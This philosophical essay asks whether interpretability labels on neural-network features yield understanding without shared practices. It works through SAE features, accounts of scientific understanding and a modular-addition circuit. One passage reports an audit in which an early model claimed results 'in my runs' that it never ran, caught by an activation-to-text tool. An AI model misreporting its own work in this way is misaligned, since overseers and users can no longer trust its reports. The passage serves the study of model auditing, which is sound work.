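# Does interpretability need practices shared by researchers and models to count as understanding?

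## The question and the terms it uses

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts and the causal interactions among them. Researchers look for parts of a network that respond to something recognisable, such as a curve in a picture or a mistake in a computer program, and name those parts. They then use the names to explain what the network does.

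A philosophical worry that goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein is that nobody may be able to apply a concept correctly or incorrectly outside a shared practice, which is a regular activity whose participants use the concept, correct one another's use of it and respond to correction. If so, there may be nothing that makes the names for a network's parts correct, and explanations that rely on those names may fall short of understanding. The *practice requirement* is the claim that interpretability yields understanding only if researchers and models share practices that anchor the concepts used.

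### What researchers find inside a network

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results and passes on a single number. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Nobody decides in advance what a given neuron will respond to, which is why a trained network needs explaining. In a language model, the input is text split into short pieces called tokens, and the output is a prediction of the next token.

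An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for a given input. Activations hold a good deal of information about what the network is doing, but Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) write in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that "as lists of raw numbers", activations are opaque to a human reader.

One way to read them is geometric. A list of numbers picks out a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, and one can ask how far the point lies in some chosen direction. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, looked for meaningful directions in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic. They used sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that learn to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list.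 Their longest list had about 34 million entries, and one of these was active on texts about the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. "Active" has an exact meaning here. The strength of a direction on a given token is

*f*(*x*) = max(0, *w* · *x* + *b*)

where *x* is the activation, *w* a list of learned weights and *b* a learned constant. One multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds everything up together with the constant, and writes zero if the result is negative. On an average token fewer than 300 of the millions of directions have a strength above zero.

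Almost all the texts on which the bridge direction was most active referred to the bridge. The direction was also strongly active on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. It was strongly active on pictures of the bridge too, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. So they labelled the direction "Golden Gate Bridge". A label is the human word or phrase that researchers attach to a part of a network.

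People in the field would call this direction a feature, but the word is ambiguous. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers sometimes use "feature" for a component of the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as the bridge itself. Philosophers distinguish the two as vehicle and content. The vehicle here is the direction inside Sonnet, and the content is what the direction is about. Content allows the network's state to be right or wrong. If the direction became active on a text about the Eiffel Tower, that would be an error if its content is the bridge, but not if its content is famous monuments. The label is the researchers' hypothesis about the content, and it can be wrong.

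Not everyone thinks extracted directions are the right vehicles. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that single neurons are legible in modern models and that researchers can study the network without untangling it first. The question about labels still applies to neurons, though. One neuron he describes responds to the *Titanic*, and responds weakly to voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period.

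Features also work together. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines a circuit as a set of features linked by weights, the smallest part of the network's computation that is responsible for a given task. In an image model, a curve detector may feed later neurons that respond to more complex shapes. In a hypothetical circuit for the bridge, directions for San Francisco and for suspension bridges both feed the bridge direction, which makes "Gate" more likely after "Golden". This explanation uses labels at every step.

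### How a label gets tested

There are millions of directions, too many for people to label by hand, so language models now write many of the labels. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a typical procedure. One model receives up to ten of the texts on which a feature is most active, plus a few from each quarter of the range of activation strengths, and describes the feature in one sentence. A second model receives only that sentence and a new excerpt, and predicts whether the feature is active in the excerpt. The test includes hard cases, in which the feature is inactive but a similar one is active.

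Templeton and colleagues tested the bridge label in two ways. First, a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, used a scale from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clean match) to rate about a thousand texts that activated the direction. Strong activations matched the label well, but weak ones matched it less well and included texts about other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Second, the researchers used a technique called steering to set the direction to ten times its highest recorded strength, and Sonnet then wrote text identifying itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They had more difficulty measuring how reliably the direction activates when a text is about the bridge.

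*Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the label fits only very strong activations, which by its author's rough reading of the graph make up less than a tenth of the total. On the researchers' own scale, the median text that activates the direction has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge the weak activations and suggest that strength might reflect confidence, that the autoencoder might have separated the directions badly, or that the label might be slightly wrong about what the direction does. They add that the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour. The two sides use the same measurements but disagree about how much of a direction's activity a label has to cover to count as correct, a standard that somebody or something has to set.

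### The argument in four premises

The case for the practice requirement can take the form of an argument with four premises.

- Premise 1: Understanding how a network works requires saying what some of its internal states are about.
- Premise 2: A statement of what a state is about is right or wrong only if the concept used has a standard of correct application.
- Premise 3: Such standards exist only in a shared practice.
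- Premise 4: Researchers and models share no practice that covers the model's internal states.
- Conclusion: Naming features does not amount to understanding the network.

Premise 1 has some support in how researchers in the field talk. Williams and colleagues take explaining a network by its features to mean explaining it by representations, which are components whose function is to carry information about things outside the system. Evidence for or against this premise comes from accounts of what understanding is, and from cases where researchers have explained a mechanism with or without naming what its parts represent.

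Premise 2 concerns the difference between a correct label and one that someone happens to like. If no possible text could count against the label "Golden Gate Bridge", we would learn nothing about Sonnet from it. Experiments can hardly settle this premise, and the arguments for and against it come from the philosophy of language.

The reasons for Premise 3 come from the same tradition. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), which applies Wittgenstein to language models, argues that a machine can produce a sequence that fits the rule of addition without following the rule, because following it means taking part in a practice where others can evaluate and correct the performance. The main evidence against Premise 3 comes from rival theories of content, which try to explain what a state is about by its relations to inputs, outputs, training examples or other internal states. If any of these theories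 succeeds without appeal to a practice, Premise 3 is false.

Premise 4 is the most empirical of the four. Direct evidence about it comes from experiments in which people learn concepts from models, teach concepts to models, or ask models about their own activations.

*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026), another Wittgensteinian work, goes further than the conclusion of the four-premise argument. It claims that asking why a certain neuron gives a certain result makes no sense, since the rule behind the use of a word exists only in the use. It does allow that one can study how a phrase fits into the language, and it counts interpretability research as that kind of study. Under the four-premise argument, the question about the neuron is meaningful, but a named feature does not answer it.

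The argument also requires "shared practice" to mean the same thing in Premise 3 and Premise 4. If Premise 3 requires only that some people, somewhere, have a practice of using the concept, then the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge qualifies, since millions of people talk about the bridge and correct one another. Premise 4 could then be true without undermining the label. A defender of the requirement therefore has to say who must take part in the practice and what it must be about.

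### Where the practice might lie and how much hangs on it

The shared practice could be one among researchers, who have a common language, tests and a habit of criticising one another's labels. The LessWrong post is itself part of that practice. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) states a standard of this sort, under which a unit is interpretable if a human can intuitively grasp its meaning and so distinguish the examples that activate it from those that do not. The network contributes only its activations. Now that models write and test so many of the labels, it is less clear who the participants are. *DECODE* (2026) presents a system that brings human oversight back into the process, and in its case studies three experts worked on finding where automated interpretation fails.

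A practice might also exist between human speakers and a model that learned from their language. Sonnet learned the phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" from text people wrote. It uses the phrase in conversation, and a user who spots a mistake can object and get a revised answer. People dispute whether this is participation in a practice or only a good imitation of it. One way to state the doubt is to use the distinction *Asymmetric Communication* draws between following a rule and fitting it.

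The most demanding candidate is a practice between researchers and the model about the model's own internal states. A researcher would ask Sonnet whether its bridge direction is active, compare the answer with the direction's measured strength, correct Sonnet if it was wrong, and see whether later answers improved. Researchers did not use this kind of exchange to label the bridge direction. Later experiments on introspection come closer, but Williams and colleagues report other philosophers' finding that one prominent set of results shows only *that* a model can detect that someone has altered its internal state, not that it has direct access to *what* the altered state is about.

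The requirement varies in strength as well as in location. In the strongest version, there is no understanding without the practice, however well the labels predict. In a weaker version, understanding is possible without the practice, but nobody can check whether they have it. In the weakest version, the practice only makes understanding easier, as a willing informant makes a field linguist's work faster.

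A researcher reads the texts that activate the bridge direction, labels it "Golden Gate Bridge", and then correctly predicts where it will be active. If understanding requires a shared practice, whether she understands this much of Sonnet depends on who must share it. If a practice among researchers is enough, she does, because her colleagues share the concept and can show her a text that she got wrong. If the practice has to include Sonnet and concern Sonnet's own states, she does not, even if all her predictions are correct. The network is the same in both cases. The answer is less clear if the practice is between speakers and Sonnet. That practice may well establish what the phrase means in Sonnet's output, but the direction is part of the processing that produces the output, and no user has ever corrected Sonnet on that.

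If the practice matters only for checking, her label may be right, and the question is whether fresh texts and steering are enough to check it. They can show that the direction is weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. It is less clear whether they can distinguish a faint, mistaken response to the bridge from a correct response to something wider. An exchange with the model may or may not help with this. On the weakest reading, Sonnet's answers would be one more source of evidence, and the label could be justified without them.

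### Labels in audits

The choice between these readings matters in practice because developers use labels and similar descriptions when they audit models. In its February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with sparse autoencoder features as practical tools. By December its interpretability team had moved away from seeking a full account of a network's mechanisms and towards present-day safety work. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

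A feature's label may fit only the cases researchers examined. Templeton and colleagues found a direction in Sonnet that is active on misspelt variable names, division by zero and other faults in programs, and labelled it a code-error feature. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* considers an alarm that would shut the system down whenever this direction became too active. According to the paper, the direction also responds to many things that are not errors, so the alarm would go off too often, and raising the threshold would let some real errors through.

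Recent audits rely on whole sentences as well as short labels to describe activations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an audit for the model's release in which an automated investigator read transcripts with the help of a tool that turns activations into text. In one transcript, an early version of the model had written that a game strategy won "in my runs", but the tool's description of the activations was that the model "never actually ran it in the session". The transcript supports this description, because the session had no means of running code. In another, a long conversation with a simulated user who had become dependent on the model, the tool described the activations as those of a graded exercise, although neither the user nor the model had mentioned graders. An auditor cannot tell from the conversation alone whether "graded exercise" is the right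 description or only a plausible one, and has to rely on further readouts, the model's later text and the effects of interventions.

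## What it takes to understand something

An auditor may read "graded exercise" off a model's activations, but whether the auditor then understands the model depends partly on what understanding is. Philosophers of science mostly ignored that question until about 2000. In the podcast interview *BI 225 Henk De Regt* (Brain Inspired, 2025), the philosopher Henk de Regt recalls that earlier writers regarded understanding as a pleasant feeling that comes with an explanation and has no bearing on its quality. They were right to distrust the feeling, because people have had it about explanations that explain very little by current standards, as Beisbart (2025) notes in *Digging deeper with deep learning*. More recent accounts treat understanding as an achievement, which a person can lack while feeling sure of having it.

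Most of these accounts concern understanding why or how something happens, such as why the sky is blue. Khalifa's *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* distinguishes this from other kinds of understanding, including understanding what a phrase means. The two are hard to separate in a neural network. For example, part of a researcher's explanation of why Sonnet wrote "Gate" is that a direction inside Sonnet is about a bridge, which is a claim about what the direction means.

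### Understanding a model and understanding the world with it

A neuroscientist may train a network to predict how brain cells respond to pictures, hoping to learn something about the brain. An interpretability researcher wants to understand the network itself. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta has argued that the neuroscientist faces a trade-off between prediction and understanding, because the networks that best predict the brain's responses are hard to understand.

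Crook and Kästner reply in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman* by distinguishing how easy a model is to understand from how much it teaches us about something else. In their example, five factors drive some behaviour. Bob predicts the behaviour by adding two numbers in his head. He understands this model perfectly, but his predictions are poor. Alice's model has five terms. She sometimes mixes up the multipliers and always leaves out the fifth term, but she still predicts better than Bob. Crook and Kästner conclude that Alice understands the behaviour better, although she only partly understands her model. Beisbart is more guarded about what networks can teach us. In his view, a network that correctly predicts an event explains it only if the network contains an explanation, and scientists typically do not know whether it does.

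For an interpretability researcher, the network takes the place of the brain as the thing to be explained. The lesson of Alice and Bob still applies, because a set of labelled features is a model of the network. A researcher may understand the labels perfectly, since they are ordinary English phrases, but still understand the network badly.

### Grasping a correct explanation

*No Understanding without Explanation* (Strevens, 2013) defends the "simple view" that a person understands why something happens if and only if she grasps a correct explanation of it. Grasping an explanation takes more than knowing that each part of it is true. Suppose someone knows Newton's laws and has learned from a reliable source that Kepler's laws of planetary motion follow from them, but cannot see how. She knows every part of a correct explanation and still does not understand why Kepler's laws hold.

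Later, in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, Strevens (2024) proposes that grasping a property means being able to recognise its instances. The more accurate the recognition and the more varied the instances, the better the grasp. A physics student who has learned by rote how to draw the force with which a slope pushes back on a sliding block, but is lost as soon as the set-up changes, has a poor grasp of that force. Recognition can rely on instruments but not on other people's help. If I recognise trilobites only because someone has labelled them for me, that does not count towards my grasp of what a trilobite is.

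The simple view does not mention shared practices, but it is compatible with the practice requirement. On this view, a lone researcher could understand Sonnet. Suppose her explanation is that Sonnet wrote "Gate" because its bridge direction was active. To grasp this, she has to be able to tell a direction about the bridge from one about San Francisco landmarks in general, and she needs no help from colleagues or Sonnet to do so. But her explanation is correct only if there is a fact about what the direction is about. Someone who accepts Premises 3 and 4 will reply that there is no such fact, and so no correct explanation for her to grasp. The simple view gives no reason to reject this reply.

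Khalifa adds that understanding comes in degrees, so the more completely someone grasps the correct explanations of an event and the relations among them, the better they understand it. An explanation is correct only if the statement it explains is at least roughly true and the explanation makes a difference to that statement. The explanation must also meet reasonable demands about what exists and satisfy "local constraints", which include the standards of the discipline and the interests of the inquirer.

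Ylikoski's (2019) review of Khalifa's book describes a further requirement. A person should consider several plausible explanations, compare them using the best scientific methods and evidence, and form beliefs accordingly. A researcher who looked at ten texts and wrote down the first label that came to mind, without considering alternatives, would do badly by this measure even if the label happened to be right. This account involves a practice among researchers, because methods and standards come from a discipline, but the thing being explained has no part in setting those standards.

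Scientists may also need to be able to communicate what they understand to others. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* makes this ability a condition of scientific understanding, since a person can handle an object or predict its behaviour without being able to make that knowledge explicit. The philosopher Peter Lipton described a case that suggests understanding doesn't require this ability. Someone who plays with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, may come to see why planets sometimes appear to move backwards but be unable to put it into words. Strevens accepts that this person understands, and says that she has grasped an explanation she cannot articulate. If he is right, understanding doesn't require colleagues, even though science does.

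### Skill in using a theory

De Regt starts from what scientists can do. According to Beisbart, De Regt holds that scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if it has an explanation that relies on an intelligible theory, fits the data and is consistent. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculations. For example, a physicist who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls faster and harder.

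Whether a theory passes this test depends on who is using it. Erwin Schrödinger thought Werner Heisenberg's quantum mechanics was unintelligible because nobody could visualise it, but others learned to work with the mathematics. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, de Regt and Dieks (2003) therefore let the standard of intelligibility vary with context and over time. De Regt (2015) adds in *Scientific understanding* that the crucial condition is intelligibility, not truth, so scientists can gain understanding from fictional models.

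This account depends more on a practice among researchers than the simple view does, because people acquire the relevant skills through training in a community. It also offers a way around the problem about correctness, since labels that let researchers predict what Sonnet will do could provide understanding even if there were no fact about what Sonnet's directions represent. But the labels may let researchers predict only some of what Sonnet does. From the label "Golden Gate Bridge", a researcher might well have predicted that turning the direction up would make Sonnet mention the bridge more often, but it is harder to see how anyone could have predicted that Sonnet would identify itself as the bridge.

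Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, treats understanding as knowing how to perform an epistemic activity, which is a coherent set of operations that people carry out by discernible rules to gain knowledge. Activities that fit together and serve common aims form a system of practice.

In *Is Water H2O?* (2012), Chang compares two such systems from eighteenth-century chemistry. Joseph Priestley and others held that things release a substance called phlogiston when they burn, while Antoine Lavoisier held that they combine with oxygen. Phlogiston chemists could explain combustion, respiration and the common properties of metals, but had trouble explaining why metals gain weight when they become what we now call oxides. Chang finds that each system solved problems its users cared about, and that chemists of the time had no clear reason to prefer one.

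Of the accounts designed for the study of nature, Chang's comes closest to the practice requirement, because he takes understanding to be competence in rule-governed activities. But only the chemists follow the rules, and the metal they study can correct them only in the sense that an experiment may fail. In interpretability, labelling directions, testing the labels on new texts and steering could similarly make up a system of practice, with Sonnet as its material.

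### Compression and useful falsehoods

Wilkenfeld proposes in *Understanding as Compression* that one person understands something better than another, in a given context, to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. He measures length by a version of the minimum description length principle, which selects the hypothesis *H* that makes

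*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*)

as small as possible. Here *L*(*H*) is the length of the hypothesis and *L*(*D* | *H*) is the length of the data once the hypothesis is available to describe them. A long string that alternates between 0 and 1 takes many symbols to write out, but it shrinks to "start with 0 and alternate".

We can read a label as such a hypothesis. "Golden Gate Bridge" is short and covers the strongest activations well, but each weak activation on another monument is an exception that must be added to the second term. A vaguer label has fewer exceptions but gives less information about each text. So we can compare labels without relying on anyone to correct anyone else.

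A defender of the practice requirement could object that "Golden Gate Bridge" is short only in a language that already has a name for the bridge, and that names come from shared practices. Wilkenfeld says the choice of language matters little if the language is expressive enough and the data rich enough. That helps with comparing lengths, but it doesn't explain where the words got their meaning.

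In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, Thompson reports Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording's view that any meaningful understanding of a neural network must compress it into a form a human can take in, such as a textbook. Thompson is wary of this view because the true explanation may be complex, and a preference for simple explanations may lead researchers away from it.

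Short descriptions usually leave things out or get them slightly wrong. Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik argue that such falsehoods can be part of understanding. Crook and Kästner quote Elgin's definition of understanding as a grasp of a body of information that is "grounded in fact", responds to evidence and enables non-trivial inference. Parts of that body may be false as long as the whole is grounded in fact. For example, the ideal gas model assumes that molecules do not attract one another, yet it shows behavior that real gases share. Potochnik argues in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017) that scientists simplify to reveal causal patterns, and that which pattern matters depends on their interests and on the limits of human minds. A community of researchers therefore has a role in deciding which falsehoods are useful.

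Strevens thinks that the useful falsehoods are true when properly interpreted. He reads a model that sets the long-range forces between molecules to zero as a claim that these forces make no difference to Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas. The feature label "Golden Gate Bridge" could be read just as charitably, to mean that the direction's weak activity on other landmarks makes no difference to the behaviour under discussion. Researchers could check this by setting the weak activations to zero and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

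### All of the weights, or the wrong labels

A woman could have every weight of a network and be able to run it on any input, yet be unable to say anything general about it. In one sense, nothing about the network is hidden from her. Thompson observes that we know the precise mathematical function that any given network computes, but still feel there is more to know.

On de Regt's account, she clearly does not understand the network, because exact calculation is all she can do. The answer is less clear on the simple view, since the full calculation from weights to output is arguably a correct explanation of the output. But Beisbart's survey of existing accounts lists the condition that an explanation must not contain irrelevant information, and the full calculation includes every multiplication, whether or not it affects the word in question.

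Beisbart also cites the philosopher Alison Hills, who holds that understanding why something is so requires six abilities. The woman has some of them. She can change the input slightly and run the network again to find out what would have happened. But she cannot explain the result in her own words or say what would explain a similar result.

Wilkenfeld's account of understanding as compression concerns representations that a human mind can use. The weights are a kind of compressed description, because a finite list generates outputs for a practically endless supply of inputs, but the woman who has them cannot even memorise them. She is worse off than a fellow student Wilkenfeld describes, who memorised an entire proof for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten a single step. Chang's account is the only one she partly satisfies, because she knows how to run the network.

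She lacks a general description, and there is no obvious reason it would have to come from an exchange with the network. So the case shows that knowing all the facts about the weights is not enough to understand a network, but it gives little support to the claim that understanding requires shared practices.

Imagine a researcher who labels a direction in a model "lying". He uses the label to predict where the direction will be active in passages from novels, and his predictions are very accurate. When he turns the direction up, the model writes lies. Later a colleague tries some dishonest tax returns, and the direction stays at zero. It actually responds to averted eyes, hesitation and other signs of insincerity that novelists often mention when a character lies.

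The man is in a similar position to the phlogiston chemists. They could reliably detect "dephlogisticated air", which we call oxygen, but Strevens denies that they understood combustion. He allows at most that people like them understand in a narrow sense, which requires a coherent explanation but not a true one. Khalifa says someone has "proto-understanding" if they have some grasp of how a piece of information explains, but not enough to count as understanding. Wilkenfeld notes that de Regt and Victor Gijsbers, by contrast, credit the phlogiston theorists with understanding. By that standard, the man probably did understand something about how the model handles novels.

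His label could count as a useful falsehood, depending on what he uses it for. If he only wants to explain how the model writes fiction, the difference between lies and signs of lying may not matter much. But it matters a great deal if he wants to know whether the model lies to its users, and no charitable reading of the label makes it true.

Crook and Kästner judge how well someone grasps a phenomenon by whether they can roughly predict it without exact calculation, answer a broad range of questions about it, and intervene on it. Before the tax returns arrived, the man could predict and intervene. He could also have answered questions about the direction at length, but many of his answers would have been wrong. Prediction and control are good evidence of understanding only if the tests are varied enough, and the man's tests covered too narrow a range of cases.

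A colleague found the mistake, though the man could have thought of tax returns himself. But someone might still insist that the direction is about lying but detects lies in tax returns poorly. More data on the direction's activity may not show whether the label or the model is wrong, and none of the accounts of understanding will show it either. The same problem arises with the bridge direction's weak response to other landmarks.

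### Studying people who have concepts of their own

The accounts so far grew out of the study of things like gases, planets and metals, and none requires researchers to share a practice with what they study. Peter Winch argued in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958) that the study of people is different. Every scientist has to decide when two events are of the same kind, using rules learned from other scientists. Those are the only rules to consider when studying a gas, but the people a sociologist studies follow rules too, and their rules decide what counts as doing the same thing.

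Winch uses the example of the parable in which a Pharisee and a tax collector go up to the temple to pray. He thinks that whether the two men are doing the same kind of thing is a religious question, so a sociologist of religion cannot answer it without some grasp of the religious concept of prayer. He compares the sociologist to an engineer trying to understand what his colleagues are doing, rather than one trying to understand a machine.

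Winch allowed sociologists to use terms that the people they study do not use. An economist may explain business people's behaviour by their "liquidity preference", a term they rarely use. The explanation is legitimate because the term has logical ties to concepts they do use, such as money, cost and risk.

Winch also denied that successful prediction amounts to understanding. Wittgenstein had imagined people who sell piled timber at a price that depends only on the area the pile covers, whatever its height. According to Winch, we might learn to predict very accurately what such people will do and still not understand what they are doing. In the same way, a person could know how probable each word is in Chinese without understanding Chinese. The woman with all the weights can likewise work out the probability of every next word, but if the model is writing in a language she does not know,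 she will have no idea what the text means.

Charles Taylor argued in "Interpretation and the Sciences of Man" (1971) that political science cannot be built on "brute data", facts that nobody can dispute by offering a different interpretation, as many political scientists of the time hoped. His reason was that people's concepts are part of what they do. Raising a hand is voting only among people who have the practice of voting. People in a village that decides everything by consensus may talk for hours about who gets what, but they are not negotiating if they have no idea of separate parties who bargain for their own interests and can walk away. An interpreter can defend a reading of such behaviour only by appealing to readings of other behaviour. Taylor says that someone who still cannot see the sense in it may have to change herself.

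Clot-Goudard (2024) defends a recent version of this view in *Understanding Others, Conceptual Know-How and Social World*. A child who enters a room can see at once that somebody is writing, without guessing at hidden mental states. But the child needs the concept of writing, which comes from handling pencils, copying letters and learning to read. Clot-Goudard concludes that understanding others requires taking part in the same background practices.

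He also uses an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. If a man says "I want a saucer of mud", we know what he wants, but we do not understand him until we know what he sees in it. Similarly, an auditor with an accurate readout of a model's activations might know what the model was representing but have no idea why.

One reply to this tradition is that understanding people is not a special kind of understanding. According to the "theory theory", which Clot-Goudard opposes, beliefs and desires are unobservable states that we infer because they best explain behaviour, much as a physicist infers particles. Strevens suggests that grasping facts about another person, including her values and how the world looks to her, involves the same relation as grasping any other facts. If so, someone who studies people needs to know about their concepts but need not share a practice with them.

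Alasdair MacIntyre gave another reply to Winch in 1967. He argued that the reasons people give may not be what causes them to act, so a social scientist sometimes needs a causal explanation that those people would reject. For instance, someone who acts on a hypnotist's suggestion may give a sensible reason that had nothing to do with the action. A sympathetic interpreter who accepts that reason will be wrong about why the person acted.

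In "The Natural and the Human Sciences" (1991), Thomas Kuhn challenged Taylor's contrast by arguing that natural science also depends on concepts that a community passes on. Taylor had assumed that the heavens, unlike social practices, are the same for every culture. Kuhn replied that the ancient Greeks classified what they saw in the sky differently from us, counting the Sun and the Moon as planets, and that a historian has to learn their concepts to follow their astronomy. Kuhn agreed that the natural and human sciences still differ, because natural scientists spend most of their time using their concepts to solve puzzles rather than reinterpreting them. If Kuhn is right, even the study of stars requires a practice shared among researchers, but the stars don't take part in that practice.

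I think historians are the clearest example of the limits of Winch's argument. A historian of Rome has to master Roman concepts of office, debt and sacrifice, but no living Romans can correct her, so she learns the concepts from texts, objects and other historians. Even if Winch is right that she must master the concepts of the people she studies, it doesn't follow that she must share a practice with them in which each side corrects the other. The version of the practice requirement that includes exchanges between researchers and the model is therefore stricter than what Winch required.

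### Weather or speaker

We could study a model as we study the weather or as we study a speaker. Meteorologists decide what counts as a storm, and clouds have no concepts of their own for meteorologists to get wrong. If models are like the weather, existing accounts of what it takes to understand nature apply unchanged, and researchers need at most a practice shared among themselves. If models are like speakers, researchers may also have to master the rules the model follows.

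Sonnet seems like a speaker in conversation, but its activations are harder to classify. A neuroscientist recording from the brain of someone who is praying needs the concept of prayer to say what the person is doing, but the person's neurons are not praying or following the rules of a religion. Winch's argument is about activities, and it does not obviously extend to the processes inside the people who engage in them. So Sonnet may be a speaker even if its directions are more like weather, which researchers can understand without sharing any practices with it.

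But researchers label the directions with concepts that do have rules. For example, Templeton and colleagues associate one direction in Sonnet with errors in code. Whether a line of Python contains an error depends on the rules of Python and on what the programmer was trying to do. A researcher can't settle that by choosing a convenient classification, and she can't label the direction if she can't program. There are two sets of rules here, as Winch said there would be, but the second belongs to programmers, not to Sonnet. The researcher can learn it the way anyone learns to program.

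This makes the researcher's position rather like the historian's. The network learned from what people wrote, so when a direction tracks a human concept, the practices she has to master are human ones, many of which she already knows. Her task is harder when a direction tracks something for which no human practice has a concept, because she then has no community of programmers or worshippers whose rules she could learn. Either the only rules are those researchers make up for themselves, as they do when they study storms, or the model has standards of its own, and it is unclear how she could learn them without some kind of exchange with the model.

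## Mechanistic explanation with and without named concepts

A watchmaker can explain how a clock keeps time without saying what any of its gears is about. According to Premise 1, understanding how a neural network works requires saying what some of its internal states are about. If researchers can explain some networks without doing this, as a watchmaker explains a clock, then Premise 1 is false of those networks, and understanding them doesn't depend on whether labels have a standard of correctness.

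### Parts, activities and organisation

Philosophers of science call the watchmaker's kind of explanation mechanistic. It identifies the parts responsible for a phenomenon, what each part does, and how the parts are organised to produce it together. For example, the heart moves blood round the body because its muscular walls squeeze the chambers and its valves let blood through in only one direction.

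Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms. This means breaking a behaviour down into smaller functions, finding the part that carries out each one, and testing the result, sometimes by rebuilding the system. One team traced curve detection through five layers and about 50,000 parameters of InceptionV1, an image classifier. They then set the weights of a similar circuit by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did.

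In a footnote, Kästner and Crook doubt that the structure of a trained system "necessarily needs to be explained in terms of concepts". But their own example involves neurons that researchers call curve detectors, and nobody could follow the explanation without the concept of a curve. A better test of Premise 1 is a network whose computation researchers have written down almost entirely in formulas.

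### Matching the answers and matching the steps

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets four requirements for an explanation in this field, two of which are that it be *model-level* and *ontic*. A model-level explanation concerns the neural network itself, not the larger product around it, with its prompts, tools and rules for choosing among likely words. An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. "The pen fell because the aether pushed it" gives a cause but is not ontic, because there is no aether. This requirement is stricter than de Regt's view, which lets scientists gain understanding from fictional models.

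The explanation must also be *causal-mechanistic*, meaning that it traces a chain from cause to effect without gaps. For example, an explanation of why a metal rod gets longer when heated has to include that its atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average distance between them. Saying that all metals expand with heat is not enough. Finally, the explanation must be *falsifiable*, meaning that some possible observation would count against it.

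An explanation can meet these conditions and still be wrong about a particular network. Suppose a child adds by counting on her fingers, and her teacher thinks she is adding the units and carrying the tens. The teacher's explanation predicts all her answers correctly, but she never carries anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call this explanation behaviourally faithful, because it gives the same outputs as the child, but not explanatorily faithful, because the intermediate steps differ. For a network, explanatory faithfulness is how closely the activations an explanation predicts at each layer match the network's actual activations over some set of inputs.

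Researchers can measure how well an explanation matches the network's steps without deciding what the activations are about. A full record of the network's arithmetic would match perfectly, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that such a record is always available and seldom illuminating. The woman with all the weights already had one. The hard part is finding a much shorter explanation that still matches the steps.

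### Adding on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gave one of the explanations of a trained network that is still among the most complete. Its main model was a small one-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The model learned to add modulo 113, that is, to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 20 is 120, which leaves 7. People add modulo 12 when they work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1.

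The input is two numbers and an equals sign, each a token. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It eventually got nearly all the others right too, so it had not just memorised the training examples.

The network begins by turning each number into a list of 128 learned values. Nanda and colleagues found that these lists arrange the numbers from 0 to 112 around several circles at once. On the circle with frequency *k*, the number *n* has the position

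(cos(*wn*), sin(*wn*)), where *w* = 2π*k*/113

so that going from *n* to *n* + 1 means moving *k*/113 of a full turn. The later parts of the network used only five circles, those with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

To add *a* and *b*, the network has to add their two angles. It does so by multiplying and adding coordinates, as in two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

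sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The last step gives every candidate answer *c* a score, using a third identity:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

A cosine is largest, at 1, when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. That happens here exactly when *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of 113, which means *c* is the right answer.

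For example, 100 + 20 can be computed on the circle with *k* = 14, where each step of 1 turns through about 44.6 degrees. The number 100 is at (−0.7680, 0.6404) and 20 is at (−0.9904, 0.1386). The first identity gives 0.7680 × 0.9904 − 0.6404 × 0.1386 = 0.6719, and the second gives −0.7407. These are the coordinates of 7 on this circle, so the score for 7 is 0.6719² + 0.7407² = 1.

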